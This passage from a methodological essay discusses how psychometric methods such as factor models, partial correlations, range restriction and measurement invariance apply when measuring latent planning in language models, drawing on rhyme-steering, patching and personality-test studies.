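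People then rated how the same models behaved in open-ended conversations. The self-reports correlated only 0.09 with these ratings on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, because their reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62 would have allowed correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78. Caution is the clearest case. Raters agreed most on it, yet their ratings correlated −0.14 with the self-reports. Only wordiness showed some agreement, at 0.40 (0.71 after correction), but the interval for the uncorrected value included zero.

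The questionnaire was therefore highly reliable but not valid. Even its direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's own account of whether it plans or pursues a goal would need the same check against its behaviour before it could be added to the matrix as another method.

Agreement between two automated methods can also mislead. On Contreras's scale for responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely significant ($p=0.04$, without correction for multiple tests) and comes from only 25 models, so the evidence is tentative. It is still a reason for caution in any study of planning or goals in which one language model judges another.

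No comparable matrix seems to exist for latent planning or goal-directedness. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod scheme for evaluating language models, but it covers stability, viewpoint and range of opinion, and explicitly excludes logic, arithmetic and code. It also applies most methods to only one trait each, so it could not show whether a method inflates scores across several traits. Maar and colleagues report correlations among their rhyming scores, but only for one task. Running Everitt and colleagues' block tasks and a few ability tests on the same 23 models would fill most of the behavioural column without access to activations.

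## Separating planning from general ability and shared method

A correlation of 0.70 between two planning scores may reflect general ability rather than planning, because benchmarks designed to measure quite different abilities often correlate more strongly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared twelve benchmarks on 96 versions of recent language models. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, instruction following and professional work, yet the average correlation between them was 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor, an unobserved variable inferred from correlations, accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

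Planning scores may correlate only because more capable models do better at almost everything. They may also correlate because researchers compute them from the same prompts, generated lines and steering vectors.

### Correlations among rhyming scores

Maar and colleagues computed eight scores on their couplets: the rhyme rate and the refilling score, each with and without steering; top-token change; divergence share; and two first-divergence positions. All eight correlate with how often the model rhymes, and Maar and colleagues conclude that rhyming ability and planning go together.

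They then kept only the cases where models reliably produced the right rhyme, both with and without steering. The correlations diverged, and the first-divergence positions, which they use to show how early planning begins, became especially independent of the other scores. They plot the coefficients but do not test whether the changes exceed what chance would produce. Filtering also leaves less data, so each correlation is noisier.

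Low ability could explain the original agreement between the scores. A model that rarely rhymes will have low rhyme rates with and without steering, and its lines will seldom lead back to a rhyme when it refills them. A few such models could make the scores correlate overall, even if the scores correlate only weakly among models that rhyme well.

But filtering could also have hidden a real relation by narrowing the range of scores, an effect called range restriction. Suppose two scores reflect the same property, each with a reliability of 0.70 and a total variance of 1, so they correlate at 0.70. If filtering halves the standard deviation of the true scores, their variance falls from 0.70 to 0.175, while the error variance stays at 0.30. The reliability and the correlation both fall to $0.175/0.475=0.37$, although the scores still measure the same property.

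Correcting for noise, with reliabilities recomputed on the filtered data, would help separate the two explanations. In this example, dividing the new correlation by the new reliability gives 1, so the scores still agree perfectly apart from noise. If low ability had created the agreement, the corrected correlation would drop too. Maar and colleagues have released their outputs, so others could run this check.

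Maar and colleagues suggest another explanation: once a model rhymes reliably, carrying out the plan earlier does not necessarily improve the rhyme. If so, the timing and success of planning would be different properties, and a low correlation between their scores would be correct.

Studies of general ability face the same ambiguity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main component shared by four benchmarks explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four later models. Krakauer sees this as a sign of growing specialisation, but models had also come close to the maximum score on some benchmarks, which leaves little variance to share. Four models are also too few to confirm the change, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models there can be at most three components, so the largest would explain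 at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

### Shared lines and shared vectors

Maar and colleagues describe several of their scores as measuring logically independent aspects of planning. The scores are not statistically independent, because they reuse the same material:

| Score | Uses lines written without steering | Uses lines written under steering | Uses the steering vector |
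|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme rate | Yes | No | No |
| Refilling | Yes | No | No |
| Rhyme rate under steering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refilling under steering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top-token change, divergence share and both first-divergence positions | Yes | No | Yes |

All eight scores start from the same 200 first lines, and six of them depend on the steering vector, so a poor vector can lower all six.

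Some of the agreement also follows from how the scores are defined. If the top token first changes at the ninth position of a ten-token line, at most two positions can have changed. A late first divergence therefore forces a low top-token change score, so any two scores defined this way will tend to correlate, whatever the model is doing.

The way a score is calculated can also distort it. The base versions of Gemma 2 have unusually high divergence scores but not high scores on the other measures. Maar and colleagues suspect that their fixed threshold interacts with some property of these models. They report correlations with and without the Gemma 2 base models, but exclude them from the filtered analysis. A fair comparison between filtered and unfiltered correlations should exclude these models from both.

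To measure how much shared material affects the correlation between two scores, researchers could split the 85 training lines for each rhyme family into two sets, compute a vector from each set, and use different first lines for each score. If the scores correlate at 0.70 when they share material and 0.58 when they do not, about 0.12 of the correlation came from sharing. Splitting the material would not remove the effect of lasting differences between models, such as how strongly they respond to any steering vector.

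### Holding model size fixed

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores, $x$ and $y$, would correlate among models with the same value of a third variable, $z$:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two planning scores correlate at 0.70 with each other, and at 0.80 and 0.75 with the logarithm of model size. Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is $(0.70 - 0.80 \times 0.75)/\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.75^2)} \approx 0.25$, so most of the agreement seems to have come from size.

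This estimate is imprecise. With 23 independent models, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.61. It is also sensitive to the correlations with size. Raising both by 0.05 would reduce the partial correlation to 0.06, and lowering both by 0.05 would increase it to 0.37.

Holding size fixed is an extreme form of range restriction. If relations are linear, the correlation of 0.70 falls to about 0.46 among models with half the original spread in log size, and to 0.25 among models of the same size. The partial correlation may therefore remove planning along with ability, as the filtered correlations may.

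Holding size fixed can remove most of the variance in planning, because larger models plan more. Suppose that the two scores reflect only planning and noise, and that planning correlates at 0.93 with log size and at 0.86 and 0.81 with the scores. Multiplying these numbers in pairs gives correlations of 0.70 between the scores, and 0.80 and 0.75 between the scores and log size. These are the same three correlations as before, so the partial correlation is still 0.25. But now everything the scores share is planning, and holding size fixed has removed 86 per cent of the variance in planning.

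These three correlations are not enough to determine whether size raises the scores through planning or general ability. A low partial correlation is good evidence against a planning measure only if there are other reasons to think that planning does not grow with size, and Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that it does.

Controlling for release date raises the same problem. Developers seldom publish the size of their most advanced models, so Zhu used release date instead. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Removing the effect of date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. As Zhu notes, some of what this adjustment removes is real progress, because later models have newer data, algorithms and training methods.

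Controlling for size can also remove too little, because size is a poor stand-in for ability. In Kearns's data, model size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Researchers could control for scores on ability tests instead, but these are noisy. If the correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 were with true ability, controlling for a test of ability with a reliability of 0.80 would give a partial correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.25. The extra 0.17 would come from ability the test failed to measure, though it would look like planning.

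Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version holds size fixed without statistical adjustment. If tuning raises two planning scores in the same pairs of models, size cannot be the reason. But tuning may have improved some other ability. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that it improved arithmetic on their verb test.

### Planning, ability and method in one model

A factor model estimates several influences on the scores together. Sakhawat and colleagues write an observed score as the sum of a trait, an effect of the method and random error. For planning, general ability needs its own term:

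$$x_i=\lambda_i P+\alpha_i A+\mu_i M+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's standardised score on measure $i$, $P$ is its planning, $A$ its general ability, and $M$ its response to the method, such as how readily it reacts to steering. The loadings are $\lambda_i$, $\alpha_i$ and $\mu_i$. If the factors are independent of one another and the errors are unrelated, two scores from the same method correlate at

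$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j+\alpha_i\alpha_j+\mu_i\mu_j.$$

For scores from different methods, the last term disappears. These loadings are invented:

| | Planning | Ability | Response to steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling under steering | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rhyme rate under steering | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Contribution to the correlation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The scores correlate at 0.70, but planning contributes only 0.20.

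In practice, researchers know the correlations and must infer the loadings from them, which is often impossible. If every score has a loading of 0.6 on planning and 0.6 on ability, the correlation between any two scores is $0.36+0.36=0.72$. Loadings of 0.85 on planning alone would also produce 0.72. Planning scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, however many models a researcher tests.

The study therefore needs ability tests that do not require planning, such as questions about simple facts. Fixing these tests' planning loadings at zero lets the factor model distinguish ability from planning. This assumes that the tests don't measure planning, which would probably be false for a test of long mathematical proofs. To separate planning from a response to steering, the study also needs scores for steering another property, such as the sentiment of a text. Maar and colleagues' eight scores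 include neither kind, so no factor model could determine how much of the correlation among them comes from planning, rhyming ability or steering.

The results also depend on whether the factor model assumes that planning and ability are independent. If it does, and larger networks improve at both, the factor model attributes the shared improvement to ability, and its planning factor contains only the planning that ability cannot predict. Allowing the two factors to correlate avoids this but makes the loadings harder to estimate.

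For a matrix of three constructs and three methods, a model with correlated construct factors and correlated method factors has to estimate 24 loadings and factor correlations from 36 observed correlations. If the loadings are similar in size, very different sets of values can fit almost equally well. The sample is also a problem, because *What's the plan?* has only 23 models, fewer than the number of values to estimate. Kearns describes an earlier factor analysis of 29 language models with a fit index of 0.70, below the conventional minimum of 0.90, which its authors attributed to the small sample. With so few models, it would be safer to fix some loadings in advance and report how the conclusions change with other plausible values.

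### When a factor mostly reflects size

Kearns analyzed scores for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks ranging from logic puzzles to sarcasm detection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and removing the effect of model size lowered it to 0.48.

An ordinary factor model assumes that

$$\mathbf{x}_j=L\,\mathbf{f}_j+\mathbf{e}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ contains model $j$'s scores, $\mathbf{f}_j$ its unobserved capabilities, $L$ the loadings and $\mathbf{e}_j$ the errors. When Kearns fitted this with five factors, one of them explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. It had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks, and model size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that it was mainly a stand-in for size, and suspects the same of a general ability factor that an earlier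 study had reported.

The proposed remedy, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of the capabilities:

$$\mathbf{f}_j=\mathbf{w}\ln n_j+\mathbf{u}_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of parameters, $\mathbf{w}$ states how strongly size affects each capability, and $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the part of each capability that size does not explain. Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve and not a straight line. Apart from constants, a score $x$ on a task where guessing would succeed with probability $c$ becomes

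$$x'=\ln\frac{x-c}{1-x}.$$

With two possible answers, $c$ is 0.5, so scores of 60 and 90 per cent become −1.39 and 1.39.

Instead of one dominant factor, the structured model had two of similar size, which explained 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance, and a third that explained 14 per cent. The three factors loaded on recognisably different tasks: simple counting and parsing, tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and problems that require keeping track of several steps.

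The transformation alone seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the size term may have contributed little. When Kearns fitted a model with the transformed scores but no size term, its three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Size still explained between 38 and 55 per cent of the variation in each of the structured model's three main factors, so these factors are not independent of size. The average correlation of 0.48 after removing size also suggests that the tasks share something else.

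Adding the size term improved two indices that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the other measures of fit. Kearns also tested how well each method predicted a task left out of the analysis. The structured model had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.64$), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. The analysis is exploratory, and Kearns says it cannot establish causation.

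The idea is still useful for planning, because it does not require researchers to subtract size from the scores. They could let size affect both planning and ability:

$$P_j=w_P\ln n_j+u_j,\qquad A_j=w_A\ln n_j+v_j.$$

Planning can increase with model size and still be separate from general ability. Evidence for this would be that some models plan more than their size and general ability predict, and that different planning measures identify these same models.

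Even a large factor analysis can miss a separate ability. Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of professional work measure something distinct. They did not form their own factor, but a three-factor summary of the remaining benchmarks predicted each left-out professional benchmark better than a one-factor summary did. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). This held for the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Under the linear methods, the three-factor summary also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the extra information was not specific to professional work.

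Researchers could adapt this test to planning by predicting each model's patching score from ability tests alone, then adding its refilling score and checking whether the prediction improves for models they had not used to fit it. They should also make the same comparison for something that does not involve planning, such as factual recall. If the refilling score improved both predictions equally, it would probably be adding more information about general ability.

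### Is there one planning factor?

Maar and colleagues' work on Gemma2 9B suggests that planning a rhyme and planning an answer use different parts of the network. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, carry information about the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice between the original and steered continuations. The same heads contribute little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 seems particularly important. Maar and colleagues give no comparable figures for that head, so its role is less certain. In both tasks the last feed-forward layers turn the information into specific predictions, and the researchers describe the two circuits as similar in shape but different in detail.

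Hanna and Ameisen reach a similar conclusion about Qwen-3, describing models as having "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one mechanism for every task. They think a small model may learn to plan for articles but not for couplets, because articles matter more for reducing training error and the model lacks the capacity to learn both. Successful cases do share a pattern, in which features for the planned word activate later features that prepare for it.

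Separate circuits do not rule out a single factor, because a factor describes how models differ from each other, not how any one model works. Suppose every model learns to plan for articles first, verbs second and couplets third, with a different circuit for each. Models further along this sequence will score higher on average in all three tasks, so the scores will correlate and a factor analysis may well find one factor. Krakauer makes a related distinction in human intelligence between a general factor as a statistical regularity and general intelligence as a cause of test scores. By Borsboom's causal standard, a planning factor that only summarised progress along a sequence would not be the property that the scores measure.

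Experiments could distinguish a shared ability from separate skills that models happen to acquire in the same order:

| Experiment | If planning is one shared ability | If models learn each kind separately |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model further on rhyming poems, and a copy on unrhymed poems | The first also prepares better for articles and verbs | Only its rhyming improves |
| Ablate the heads that carry the rhyme | Preparation for articles and verbs also suffers | It hardly changes |
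| Compare models of similar size and ability with different training data | Planning scores for different tasks still correlate | They depend on how common each task was in training |

The evidence so far favours separate skills, but it comes from a few fairly small models. For now, researchers would do better to start with a factor for each task and add a general planning factor only if the task factors correlate more strongly than model size and general ability can explain.

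### Changing how much planning a task needs

Comparing a model with itself avoids many of these problems, because its size and general ability stay the same. The researcher has to change how much the task depends on latent planning without changing the knowledge it requires. One way is to have the model write the later word first:

| Task | Later word still to come | Later word already written |
|---|---|---|
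| Articles | Complete "Someone who handles financial records is" | Name the profession, then complete the sentence |
| Verbs | Complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | Write how many are left, then complete the sentence |
| Couplets | Write a rhyming second line | Choose a rhyming word, then write a second line that ends in it |

Both versions of the verb task require the same subtraction and grammar. In the version where the number is already in the text, the model can read it before choosing between "is" and "are", so it doesn't need a latent plan.

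Suppose two models choose the correct verb 90 per cent of the time when they write the number first. When the verb comes first, the first model is right 85 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The second model can produce the number and match the verb to it, but usually fails to match them when it must write the verb first. In log odds, the first model's score drops by 0.5 and the second's by 3.0. The small Qwen-3 models that wrote "are 1" probably resemble the second model. As in the original tests, only the cases that call for "is" or "an" are informative.

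Intervention scores need a different comparison, because a model that has already written "accountant" may retrieve it when choosing the article. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts contain an example sentence that ends in "is a biologist". Changing this to "is the biologist" should lead the model to write "the accountant", which uses an article that doesn't depend on the noun. Ablating the "accountant" features should lower the probability of "an" after the original prompt, but have much less effect on "the" after the changed one. If it lowered both equally, the score would reflect how easily ablation disrupts the model rather than how well it plans.

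These comparisons could still reflect difficulty rather than planning, because weaker models may lose more from any change that makes a task harder. A researcher could test for this by making the subtraction harder while keeping the word order the same. If the models that dropped most on the planning comparison also dropped most here, the planning comparison would mostly be measuring how well models cope with difficulty.

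Differences between scores are also noisier than the scores themselves. If the two versions of a task have equal variances and reliabilities of 0.85, and correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the difference is $(0.85-0.70)/(1-0.70)=0.50$, so the test would need more prompts than either version alone. But if the drops for articles, verbs and couplets still correlated across models, and harder subtraction did not produce the same pattern, general ability would no longer explain the correlation well, and a single planning factor would be much more plausible.

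## Comparing model families and sizes on one scale

Even if the scores reflect a single planning ability, the same score may indicate different amounts of planning in different models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that latent planning emerges with scale, and Maar and colleagues compare 23 models from four families. Both comparisons rely on the assumption that equal scores mean equal amounts of planning.

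The measurement equation for a reflective construct makes the assumption explicit if its intercept and loading may differ between groups. For measure $i$ in group $g$, which may be a family or a size,

$$x_i=\nu_{ig}+\lambda_{ig}P+\varepsilon_i.$$

The intercept $\nu_{ig}$ is the score a model with no planning would get, and the loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is how much the score rises for each unit of planning $P$.

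Suppose two model families have a planning level of 1 and a loading of 0.30, but their intercepts are 0.10 and 0.25. Apart from error, the first family scores 0.40 and the second 0.55, although they plan equally well. If the second family's planning level were only 0.7, it would score 0.46 and still look better.

In Hanna and Ameisen's article test, larger models may have better recall of "an" partly because they have a weaker habit of writing "a", and not only because they plan more. Suppose a small model gives "an" a probability of 5 per cent before "accountant" and 1 per cent before "biologist", and a large one gives it 60 and 22 per cent. With greedy decoding, the small model never writes "an" and the large one writes it whenever it should. Yet changing the noun from "biologist" to "accountant" raises the log odds of "an" by about 1.7 in both models. Comparing log odds between the two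 kinds of prompt would therefore remove the effect of the habit.

### Three levels of invariance

Measurement invariance in the full sense, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 definition by Meredith, requires models with the same level of the construct to have the same distribution of scores in every group. Researchers usually test weaker conditions, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What must be equal in every group | What it permits | A claim that needs it |
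|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which measures reflect which construct | Comparing the pattern of relations | Refilling and patching both reflect planning in Gemma and in Qwen |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Comparing the size of changes and differences within groups | Instruction tuning adds more planning in Gemma than in Qwen |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Comparing averages | Gemma plans more than Qwen, or large models plan more than small ones |

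Showing that planning grows with scale requires scalar invariance across model sizes, even within one family. If the intercept rises with size, scores will rise even if planning stays the same. Metric invariance matters for comparing rates of growth. An increase of 0.5 in planning raises the score by 0.15 if the loading is 0.30, but by 0.075 if the loading is 0.15.

The usual test is a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. In a confirmatory model, as Kearns explains, the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, based on which construct each measure should reflect. The researcher fits this model to all groups, first with the other parameters free to differ between groups, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well, and checks whether each restriction makes the fit clearly worse. If the first version fits badly within the groups, configural invariance fails and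 there is no point in testing the restrictions.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied this sequence to questionnaire answers from men and women simulated by a language model. It measured fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The CFI was .954 with free parameters, .953 with equal loadings and .932 with equal intercepts. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than .01 counts against invariance. The loadings therefore passed but the intercepts did not, so a difference between the two groups' average scores would be hard to interpret.

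A single score cannot pass or fail such a test, because a gap of 0.15 between two families, with a loading of 0.30, could come from a difference of 0.5 in planning or from different intercepts. Using several measures can help separate these explanations. If three measures have loadings of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, a difference of 0.5 in planning should produce gaps of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20. Gaps of 0.15, 0 and 0 would suggest that only the first measure's intercept differs. But if one family responds more strongly to every kind of steering, all its steering scores may rise together, which would look the same as more planning.

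Adding a term for each family does not solve this problem. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a term to capture differences between families in how performance scales. If it were added to a single planning score, it would absorb differences in both planning and intercept.

The larger obstacle is that Maar and colleagues have about six models per family, far too few to fit a factor model in each.

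### Known differences between models

Models differ in several ways that could change the intercept or loading of a planning score. One is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Gemma 2's tokeniser has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents 72 per cent of the rhyming words in Maar and colleagues' data as single tokens. The figure is 67 per cent for Gemma 3 and 51 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen3, whose vocabularies are little more than half as large. It may be easier for a model to rhyme with a word that is a single token. Maar and colleagues point out that the tokeniser cannot explain differences between sizes or training stages within a family, since those models share one.

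Maar and colleagues' test on single-token words also suggests that differences in tokenisation between families matter little. They also compared the vectors each model starts from when it reads a token, since these may carry information about sound. Rhyming words had about equally similar vectors in most models, but unusually dissimilar ones in Gemma 3 1B. That might explain some of this model's low scores, although its instruction-tuned version still rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models. They made no such check for steering strength or the choice of layer.

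The high divergence scores of the base Gemma 2 models look like a shifted intercept, because these models do not also score high on the other measures. The tokeniser cannot be the whole cause, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models use the same one. The anomaly also shows that a model family is not always the right group to compare. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests using mixture models to find groups of language models within which test questions work the same way. This could reveal groups that nobody had thought to define, but it would require far more language models than any planning study has included.

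Maar and colleagues' results also depend on the measure. Most of their scores rise with model size, but first-divergence positions differ much less between sizes. The timing of planning may be a separate property that grows slowly, or the first-divergence positions may have low loadings. Using only these positions would have shown little growth with scale.

When comparing model families, it is easy to patch the wrong token because tokenizers differ. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends in a comma. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, so the last word is one token before the line break. Gemma 3 keeps them separate, so the last word is two tokens before it. A researcher who always patched one token before the line break would patch the comma in Gemma-3-27B, where Ma and Rui found almost no effect in any layer, and miss the strong effect at the last word.

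The merged token also does not seem to explain why patching the line break fails in Qwen3 and Llama 3. Patching fails in the smaller Gemma 3 models too, although they keep the tokens separate. In Maar and colleagues' published examples, the first lines have no final comma, and steering at the line break still had little effect in Qwen3 and Llama 3. The difference between the models therefore seems real.

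Layers do not correspond across models either. The largest models that Ma and Rui tested have 64 layers (Qwen3), 62 (Gemma-3) and 80 (Llama). Choosing the same relative depth in each model can mislead. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer at about 44 per cent of each model's depth, which would be layer 27 in Gemma-3-27B, but patching the line break in that model begins to work only around layer 30. It is safer to choose the best layer for each model separately, using prompts that the final test does not use.

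Larger models usually have wider hidden states, which give a probe more input features. Ma and Rui partly control for this by comparing probes at two positions in the same model. But they report the largest gap across all layers, and a deeper model has more chances to produce a large gap by chance alone.

No single steering strength suits every model, or even every vector. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues used a multiplier of 400 for a vector made from a probe's weights and 100 for one made from sparse features. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for the new rhyme by 7, values they found by hand. If these values suit larger models better, steered rhyme rates will rise with size for a reason unrelated to planning.

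Learned features are the hardest part to match across models. Hanna and Ameisen studied only the Qwen-3 family, partly because nobody had trained transcoders for similarly capable models in other families. They also had no transcoders for Qwen-3 32B, so they tested its behaviour but not its features. In the Qwen-3 models whose features they examined, separate features represent a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant, whereas Maar and colleagues found a single feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". A search rule written for one family could therefore miss the features in another. However, the two teams used different kinds of feature-learning network, so this difference may come from the tools rather than the models.

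Feature quality also affects comparisons between model sizes. When Hanna and Ameisen steered stories towards particular words, larger models adapted the surrounding text more often. They think this is probably because their search found more local planning features in those models. Better transcoders for the smaller models might reduce the gap.

### Using prompts as repeated observations

With so few models, a researcher can treat prompts as the cases and fit a factor model within each one. Maar and colleagues' 200 first lines would give 200 cases per model, although lines that share a rhyme are not independent. For prompt $j$ in model $m$, the equation becomes

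$$x_{ijm}=\nu_{im}+\lambda_{im}(P_m+p_{jm})+\varepsilon_{ijm},$$

where $P_m$ is the model's average planning and $p_{jm}$ is how far its planning on this prompt differs from that average.

This design can show whether the measures are related to each other in the same way in each model. Suppose refilling and patching scores rise and fall together across prompts in Gemma but are unrelated in Qwen, even though both scores vary and are reliable in each model. A single factor would then fit only Gemma, and configural invariance would fail.

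Loadings are harder to compare across models because, if planning varies more between prompts in one model, all of that model's scores will move together more strongly. Researchers can compare the ratio of two loadings, for example by checking whether refilling is twice as sensitive to planning as patching in both models. To compare the loadings themselves, they need a common unit of planning.

We cannot tell from this design which model plans more, because a model's average score is $\nu_{im}+\lambda_{im}P_m$ and adding prompts only makes the estimate of this sum more precise. If the loading $\lambda_{im}$ is 0.30, an average of 0.55 could come from an intercept $\nu_{im}$ of 0.25 and a planning level $P_m$ of 1, or from an intercept of 0.10 and a planning level of 1.5.

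To estimate the intercept, a researcher needs prompts on which the model cannot be planning for the property being measured. For refilling, these could be lines written after a request for unrhymed verse. For divergence scores, the researcher could steer with random vectors of the same strength as the rhyme vectors. In the two-family example, these tests should give scores of about 0.10 and 0.25, and subtracting them would remove the false gap. The correction fails if the models still plan a little on the control prompts, or if the control changes something besides planning.

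### When only some measures are invariant

Partial invariance means that some measures have the same loadings and intercepts in every group while others do not. The researcher lets the parameters of the non-invariant measures differ between groups and uses the invariant ones, called anchors, to put the groups on a common scale. In the example with gaps of 0.15, 0 and 0, the second and third measures would be the anchors, and the two families would have equal estimated levels of planning.

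At least two anchors are necessary, because a single anchor can't be checked against another. The majority of measures can also be wrong, for example if two steering scores share a bias in favour of one model family and a sound refilling score differs from them. The anchors should therefore use different methods, and the researcher should choose them using data that isn't used in the comparison.

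Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did something similar with individual test questions. They looked for differential item functioning, where equally able members of different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. On five benchmarks with results from 1,823 to 5,000 models, they estimated ability without using family labels and measured how far each family's answers departed from what ability predicted. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and rescored models from another.

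Overall rankings barely changed. But some pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. In four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 per cent of these pairs did so, compared with 11 to 25 per cent when the same number of questions was chosen at random. In the fifth benchmark, the two rates were about the same. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

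A large gap between two planning scores may therefore survive a change of prompts, but a gap of a point or so between families is weak evidence of a real difference. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the questions they kept are a better measure, and some of the differences they removed may have reflected real ability. Dropping every prompt on which two families differ could likewise remove real differences in planning.

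### What happened with personality tests

Personality questionnaires designed for people can transfer badly to language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and openness. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. This agreement bias, which is zero when answers are consistent, was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and up to 1.5 for the others. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 per cent of about a million human respondents.

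They then had each model answer as 100 different characters, the same design as using prompts as cases. People's answers to the questionnaire form five clear groups, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. A five-factor model had a CFI of at most .58, well below the usual standard of .95. Because the fit was so poor within each model, they could not test loadings or intercepts. Reliability was still high, reaching .94 for Llama 2, so consistent answers did not show that the test measured the same traits in models as in people.

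In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with one question about being inventive. Its standardised loading on openness was .60 in a human sample but only .25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so openness explained about 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers and 6 per cent in GPT-4's. But standardised loadings also depend on how much the trait varies. If openness had only 12 per cent as much variance between GPT-4's runs as between people, the same underlying loading would give .25. Repeated runs of one model may well differ that little, so this example alone does not show that metric invariance fails. Planning studies should therefore compare unstandardised loadings. Otherwise, a measure will seem poor in a family whose models all plan about equally.

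Newer models do better, though not equally well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared human answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of models simulating people. In one comparison, with only demographic information, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b reproduced the expected groups of questions. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so once one question was removed, and Qwen 3.5 Plus needed more removed. When the models instead received results from decision-making experiments, Qwen 3.5 Plus failed even the configural test. Both the model and the prompt can therefore affect whether a test keeps its structure.

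*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang et al., 2025) objects that factor tests of this kind are "both trivial and irrelevant" for language models. Even human populations often fail them; one widely used questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures. Simulated personalities are still much further from human ones, so a test they are bound to fail cannot show whether they are improving. The paper argues that the field needs tests suited to these larger differences.

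A fixed pass mark can be uninformative. In the 2023 study, a model with one factor per trait fitted people's answers about as badly as GPT-4's, with CFIs of .79 and .78. The test did find a difference once the researchers used a model suited to people. With three sub-scales per trait, the CFI rose to .90 for people and fell to .55 at best for GPT-4.

Invariance tests also measure how much loadings differ, so researchers can track the size of that difference from one generation of models to the next, which would show the progress that Bai and colleagues want to see. Their own method compares how average trait scores change with age in simulated and real people. This comparison assumes metric invariance, meaning that a given change in the score reflects the same change in the trait for both groups. When invariance tests fail in human studies, researchers have often allowed partial invariance,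 and Bai and colleagues cite a study of 12 countries that made useful comparisons this way.

The objection is weaker for planning, where the aim is to compare networks with each other, not with people. A test designed for language models can have a stable structure. When Contreras left out each of 17 developers' models in turn, at least 90 per cent of the questions stayed on the same factor every time. The exception was the wordiness factor, whose pattern changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Planning studies could run this check even with few models per family. In Contreras's study, however, the strict factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of .528, and the self-reports hardly matched behaviour. A stable structure therefore makes scores easier to compare but does not show what they measure.

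### Reporting a comparison when invariance fails

A planning study can still report useful comparisons if it limits each claim to what its measures support:

1. State the claim and the level of invariance it needs before collecting data.
2. Match positions by their role, such as the last word of the line, and print the tokens for each family. Choose layers and steering strengths for each model on separate prompts, and report results at several strengths.
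3. Run control prompts that call for no planning, and report each model's score on them beside its main score.
4. Look for measures whose gaps between groups are out of line with the rest. Report the comparison with all measures and with the anchors alone.
5. Give a range for the difference in planning. Suppose the gap is 0.15, the loading is 0.30 in both families, and the control prompts put the difference in intercepts between 0.05 and 0.12. The difference in planning is then between 0.10 and 0.33 units, instead of the 0.50 that the raw scores suggest.
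6. Leave one family out at a time and say which conclusions change.

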